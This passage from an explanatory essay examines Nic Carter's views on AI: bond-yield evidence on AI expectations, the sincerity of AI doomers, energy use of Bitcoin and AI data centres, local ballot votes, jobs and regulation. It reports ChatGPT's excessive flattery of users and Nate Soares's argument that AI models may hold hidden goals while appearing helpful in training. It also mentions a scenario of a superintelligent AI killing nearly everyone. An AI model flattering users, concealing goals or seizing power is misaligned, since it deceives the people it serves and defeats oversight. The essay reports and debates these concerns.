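Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent. An AI boom with 30 per cent growth would give 31 per cent, because people who expect to be rich also see little reason to save. A 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction would also raise the real rate, by about ten points, through ρ.

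Chow and colleagues pointed out in a January 2023 forum post, which grew into the paper, that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The paper adds evidence for the growth part of the formula. Across several countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth correlated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, but expected growth accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in rates.

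In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked yields on US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, though on the simple theory impressive releases should have raised them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the paper's simplest model, the average release either cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty) by about 0.1 percentage points, or cut expected consumption growth by half that.

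The data have possible explanations other than investors growing calmer as AI improves, though Carter could read them that way. The economist Caleb Maresca has a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate drops to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares while the households that buy safe bonds expect to do worse. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households save more because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control later, and interest rates rise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of the bond study, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their own control but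 rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. A trader who foresees a bank failure can get rich from it, and other traders will notice, but one who foresees extinction can only spend more beforehand. A great many others would have to do the same to move the price of government debt. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors are not planning for imminent doom, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether the doomers themselves are sincere.

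### Insincerity and the odds of doom

If Carter is right and every doomer is bluffing, their stated probabilities are worthless as testimony, and anyone who worries about AI only because experts say they are worried should worry less. That would weaken the doomers' case, since they often cite surveys and open letters. But their arguments about AI would be as good or bad as before. Similarly, cigarettes cause cancer even if a doctor who smokes privately doubts the research or doesn't care about his own health.

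Sincere belief in a prediction doesn't show that it is true either. Mowshowitz notes that religious groups have often expected Judgment Day on a particular date and made poor decisions because of it. The sacrifices they made were good evidence that they believed the prediction, but didn't make the date any more likely to be right.

It isn't clear that Carter meant to draw the larger conclusion. Blockchain.News took his post as a possible sign that fears of AI were overstated, but that was the site's own interpretation, offered as trading advice. A similar confusion followed Hubinger's statement in September 2026. Axios says many people dismissed it as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Even if it was marketing, someone would still have to work out whether it was true.

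### What he says about AI itself

Carter knew of at least one paper from the other side. Upcarta, a site that collects public figures' recommendations, credits him with one mention of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", an early argument that a powerful AI need not share human goals. The listing is undated and doesn't quote him, so it doesn't show what he thought of the paper.

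His posts from 2025 are mostly enthusiastic about AI. In March he joked about AI safety experts' alarm and looked forward to robots, according to a paraphrase in Blockchain.News' *Nic Carter Highlights AI Safety Concerns and Excitement for Technological Advancements* (2025). On 12 June, four weeks after the post about doomers, he ranked *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very rapid progress, among the best sources on AI (Blockchain.News' *AI 2027 and Situational Awareness* (2025)). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In October he said that a book by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel needed footnotes to say that models could already do things the text said they could not (Blockchain.News' *AI Models Advancing Faster Than Publications* (2025)).

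By 2026 he was ruder about the forecasts. In Threadguy Live's *How AGI Might Break Crypto Forever*, a podcast interview, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant models good enough for most white-collar tasks, had arrived in December 2025. (The notes to a 2025 interview, The Aubservation's *Nic Carter on Bitcoin Maxis, AI Supercycle & NYC's Future*, already list "AGI is already here" among its topics.) He thought people had expected superintelligence or catastrophe to follow because they had read too much "rationalist science fiction", in which he included Yudkowsky and *AI 2027*. "I just never thought it would be the apocalypse," he said, adding that events were proving him right. Unemployment does frighten him. He guessed that 30 per cent of white-collar jobs were at imminent risk and saw little hope in retraining. His opinion of *AI 2027* seems to have fallen,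 but he reports no change in his view of extinction.

His closest thing to a technical argument is that AGI is here and nothing terrible has happened. This counts against anyone who predicted disaster as soon as models could do office work, but only weakly against Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear systems far more capable than people. Carter conceded in the same interview that *AI 2027* still had a year to run. He also grants more of their case than he seems to notice. When he explains why new jobs won't replace the old ones, he talks of "the automation of all cognitive tasks". Those tasks include AI research, and in most doom scenarios AI advances from office work to superintelligence by improving AI.

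Carter doesn't appear to have made an argument about whether people can control AI. Soares sets out the case for concern in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Engineers don't write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They run a training process that adjusts an enormous network until it performs well, and they understand the process far better than the result. When ChatGPT began flattering users too much, OpenAI could not find the flattery and delete it, and telling the model to stop largely failed. Soares thinks that training instils drives that only partly match what the trainers wanted, and that the gap will widen as AI gets more capable. He compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which kept people healthy until they could make junk food such as Oreos.

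The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that each generation of models had been better behaved than the last. Soares answered that an AI with good goals and an AI with odd ones would both look helpful in training, so the improvement doesn't show which kind we have, and the strange failures are more informative. He has a point, but it makes his view hard to refute with good news. His analogy with evolution is also loose, because nobody inspected evolution's results and tried again. Someone defending Carter's optimism could therefore argue that testing and retraining will keep pace with capability. Hubinger, whose job is to make sure they do, said in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

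## Growth, electricity and regulation

Carter's case for building AI quickly starts from an argument about electricity that he first made for Bitcoin. Miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins and fees, so miners keep buying power as long as that income exceeds their electricity bill. *The Last Word on Bitcoin's Energy Consumption* (Carter, 2020) answered critics who called this waste: "Something duly purchased cannot, by definition, be a waste." Carter wrote that nobody asks Netflix or people with Christmas lights to justify their electricity, and that Bitcoin's users pay for theirs too.

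This is a good answer to people who merely dislike Bitcoin, but a price shows only that the buyer gains. Suppose a miner pays $50 for a megawatt-hour of electricity and uses it to earn $55, while pollution from the power station does $10 of harm to other people. The miner is $5 better off, but if the power company just breaks even, everyone together is $5 worse off. Carter conceded in the same essay that mining causes carbon emissions. He has wavered on whether miners owe anyone a justification. In 2020 he said that nobody really decides which industries deserve energy by weighing their usefulness. A year later, in a Harvard Business Review article that the NZ Herald reprinted, he wrote that the crypto community had to show Bitcoin was worth the resources it used.

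He also argued that miners often use power nobody else wants. The Chinese province of Sichuan had built twice as much hydroelectric capacity as its grid could handle, and electricity is expensive to send far, but miners can set up near the dams. Carter compared this to Iceland, which uses its cheap power to smelt imported ore and so in effect exports energy as aluminium. His own figures in the 2021 article limit the argument. Sichuan and neighbouring Yunnan did about half of the world's Bitcoin mining in the wet season but only about 10 per cent in the dry season, when roughly two-fifths of the world's mining had to run on power from elsewhere. China banned mining altogether later in 2021.

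By March 2022 Carter was putting more weight on flexibility. In *Crypto Mining, the Energy Crisis and the End of ESG*, Carter (2022) described miners as selling insurance to grid operators, because they switch off when power is short. Electricity is a mine's main running cost. If its coins bring in $80 per megawatt-hour and a heatwave pushes the price of power to $500, the mine loses $420 on every megawatt-hour it uses, so it stops. Carter thought such customers would make wind and solar farms more profitable and help grids rely on them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects that Texas, his main example, has seen no matching fall in generation from non-renewable sources. A mine that shuts down for the most expensive hours of the year still buys power the rest of the time, possibly from a gas plant.

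The same essay contains his clearest attack on degrowth. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, gas prices had soared, and Carter blamed Germany's Greens for giving up nuclear power and leaving the country dependent on Russian gas. He urged Americans to abandon "neo-Malthusian ideas of de-growth or energy shame", by which he meant the belief that people must ration themselves because the planet can't support them. He wanted more shale gas and nuclear power, and a slower transition to a cleaner grid. Germany's experience shows the danger of closing power stations before their replacements are ready, but it is a poor example of degrowth because the Greens planned to replace nuclear power with wind and solar.

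### From Bitcoin mines to AI data centres

In March 2023, Carter reacted to a Bloomberg report on AI's carbon footprint, though no copy of his reaction is known. The report seems to survive as Energy Connects' *Artificial Intelligence Is Booming—So Is Its Carbon Footprint*. It compared AI with Bitcoin, whose network used as much electricity as Argentina. Training GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, had taken 1.287 gigawatt-hours, about what 120 American homes use in a year. At the rate Carter gave in 2021, the Bitcoin network used that much every six minutes. Someone who had spent years defending Bitcoin could fairly have found the alarm about AI premature. But GPT-3 was only one model, and answering users' questions can take more than twice as much power as training.

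The argument that a technology's value justifies its energy use works better for AI than it did for Bitcoin. In CoinDesk's *Why AI's Energy Use Isn't Demonized Like Bitcoin's* (2024), the columnist George Kaloudis, who had also defended Bitcoin's energy use, pointed out that ordinary people can see what AI is for. He expected it to be a long time before energy use became a main argument against AI.

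Carter's assurance that Bitcoin's electricity consumption would not grow out of control does not apply to AI. The Bitcoin network halves the reward for mining about every four years, so miners can afford less and less electricity unless the coin's price keeps doubling. AI has no such mechanism. The computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the largest machines now draw as much power as a medium-sized city.

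AI data centres also usually need steady power. Their owners have spent billions of dollars on chips that lose value whether they run or not, and customers expect an answer at once. If rented chips bring in $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the owner will keep them running when power costs $500, the price at which the mine shut down. Training runs can pause, so some AI computing could be flexible, but somebody would have to pay the owner far more than a miner to stop.

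In June 2024 Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, agreed to adapt some of its sites and provide 200 megawatts of power for chips belonging to CoreWeave, the AI computing company in which Carter has a stake. The deal gave CoreWeave large sites that already had electricity, so it did not have to wait to build and connect its own. It also gave Core Scientific a tenant when mining was becoming less profitable, since the reward for mining a block had halved again that April.

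Carter deserves credit for predicting in the 2022 essay, eight months before ChatGPT, that other kinds of computing would take over the miners' sites if Bitcoin disappeared. But when a mine becomes an AI data centre, the grid usually loses a flexible customer, and Carter had cited that flexibility as a reason to welcome mines.

### Could AI take 30 per cent of the power?

According to Blockchain.News' *AI Data Centers Power Use 30%+* (2025), Carter posted on X on 29 October 2025 that computing per person would rise by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the next decade, that AI data centres could take more than 30 per cent of total power, and that this was already happening. His exact words are not available. The site wrote "total power" in its summary and "global power" in its commentary, so it is unclear whether he meant the United States or the world. It is also unclear when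 the decade starts, because a second Blockchain.News summary treats the figure as a prediction he made in 2019 and 2020, in which case the decade is nearly over.

Data centres used about 4.5 per cent of American electricity in 2024. If other use stays flat, they would have to use about nine times as much to reach 30 per cent of the total. With total use in 2024 set at 100 units, data centres would grow from 4.5 units to 40.9 while other use stayed at 95.5, and 40.9 / (40.9 + 95.5) = 0.30. That is growth of 25 per cent a year for ten years, and the country would need 36 per cent more electricity overall. The table compares this with the other readings of the post, again with other use flat.

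| Reading of the forecast | Growth needed | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, 4.5 per cent to 30 per cent in ten years | 9-fold | 25 per cent |
| US, 4.5 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2030 | 9-fold | 44 per cent |
| World, 3 per cent in 2030 to 30 per cent in 2035 | 14-fold | 69 per cent |

If Carter meant 30 per cent of the world's electricity, he was almost certainly wrong about the date. *Powering Data* (Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that data centres will use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. It also forecasts that their consumption will triple by 2035, which would still leave it far below 30 per cent.

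The American version is less far-fetched. *Powering Intelligence* (2025), from EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, gives four scenarios in which data centres use between 4.6 and 9.1 per cent of American electricity in 2030. The highest assumes growth of 15 per cent a year. At that pace, the share would reach about 16 per cent in 2035, roughly half of Carter's figure. But those scenarios are about two years old, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a report to Congress in December 2024, projected a share of 6.7 to 12 per cent as early as 2028. The top of that range implies growth of about 27 per cent a year, slightly faster than Carter's figure requires. He would be right if that growth lasted twice as long as the laboratory forecast, which is unlikely but not absurd.

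Two details make the forecast harder to meet. Carter spoke of AI data centres, while the 4.5 per cent covers all data centres, most of which did other work in 2024, so AI's electricity consumption would have to grow far more than ninefold. If computing per person rises a thousandfold while data centres use nine times the electricity, they must also do about 110 times as much computing per unit of electricity, an improvement of 60 per cent a year. If chips improve more slowly, either computing will grow less than a thousandfold or data centres will need even more electricity.

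### Bills, emissions and the November votes

*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, offers a more careful version of Carter's principle. It argues that electricity use is not a problem in itself but becomes one if it raises household costs, makes the grid less reliable or harms the environment. Carter's rule about purchases leaves out all of these effects because they fall on people other than the buyer and seller.

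Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on how much it costs to serve. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year on power stations and lines and sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data centre buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and serving it adds $100 million a year, the charge falls to about $92 for everyone. If serving it adds $400 million, the charge rises to about $117, and households pay part of the data centre's costs unless the regulator bills it separately. EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised on 5 November 2026 to cover electricity and infrastructure costs at its future sites. The promise covers only sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, so it would not cover a converted mine that OpenAI rented.

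Kim and colleagues expect renewables to supply more than half of data centres' power by 2030, with gas and coal still important in the United States and China. According to the newsletter Slow Boring, data centres' emissions, water use and land use are modest beside those of farming or industry, but any large new source of demand is awkward for a country already struggling to meet its climate targets. National comparisons also reveal little about the effect on a town that is short of water. Carter made a similar point in 2020, when he complained that critics quoted Bitcoin's worldwide consumption and ignored where the power came from. American data centres are also geographically concentrated, with 15 states accounting for about 80 per cent of their electricity use in 2023, by EPRI's estimate.

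Energy soon became a main argument against AI, as Kaloudis had expected. On 3 November 2026, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ballotpedia's count of 46 out of 47 includes six earlier votes. The measures were spread over ten states, and voters' concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate hostility nationally. They also don't prove that data centres had raised anyone's bills. But a company that wants to build in one of these places now needs local support as well as a supply of electricity.

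Carter is not known to have commented on the votes. He generally favours producing more power when it is expensive, and in 2022 he wanted shale gas and nuclear plants to bring prices down. This would help in the long run, but a nuclear plant can take a decade to build and a data centre perhaps two years, so households could pay more in the meantime.

### Jobs

Carter is gloomier about work than about electricity. His forecast of heavy white-collar job losses fits poorly with his view of growth. An employer who replaces a clerk with an AI model has "duly purchased" the computing, but the price doesn't include the clerk's loss. Faster growth could still make the country richer and pay for generous support for people who lose their jobs. Carter has no known proposal for sharing the gains, though if his forecast is right, this would be one of the largest questions in politics.

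### Licensing and AI law

Carter has made no known statement on licensing AI models, state AI laws, a pause in development or the federal AI bills of 2026, so his likely objections have to be inferred from what he says about banks. Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Someone with Carter's view of Operation Choke Point 2.0 would expect officials to misuse that power.

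His admiration for competition among Scottish banks suggests another objection, made by many investors, that rules protect companies that are already large. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.2 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with $5 million can't enter the market. A licensing office could also favour established companies by processing other companies' applications slowly.

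The reply is that this depends on how legislators write the rule. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the start-up avoids them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, which suggests they didn't expect it to shield them from competitors. A threshold can still discourage a challenger that is about to cross it, but it is a much smaller barrier than requiring every developer to get a licence.

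By the standard Carter applied to banking regulators, a statute with clear thresholds and a right of appeal is better than a licence that depends on an official's judgement. He might oppose both, but his past arguments are strong only against the licence.

### Whether he is an accelerationist

Carter is not known to have called himself e/acc. Supporters often add the label to their names on X, whereas Blockchain.News' copy of his profile gives his name as "nic golden age carter". This is only slight evidence that he doesn't identify with the movement, since people often change these names for fun. He shares its main practical conclusions, that society should produce much more energy and use much more computing, but he had argued for abundant energy before e/acc became well known in 2023. His reasons were national security, cheap power and the freedom to buy what one values. He also openly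 fears mass unemployment, which is unusual in a movement that treats faster automation as good news.
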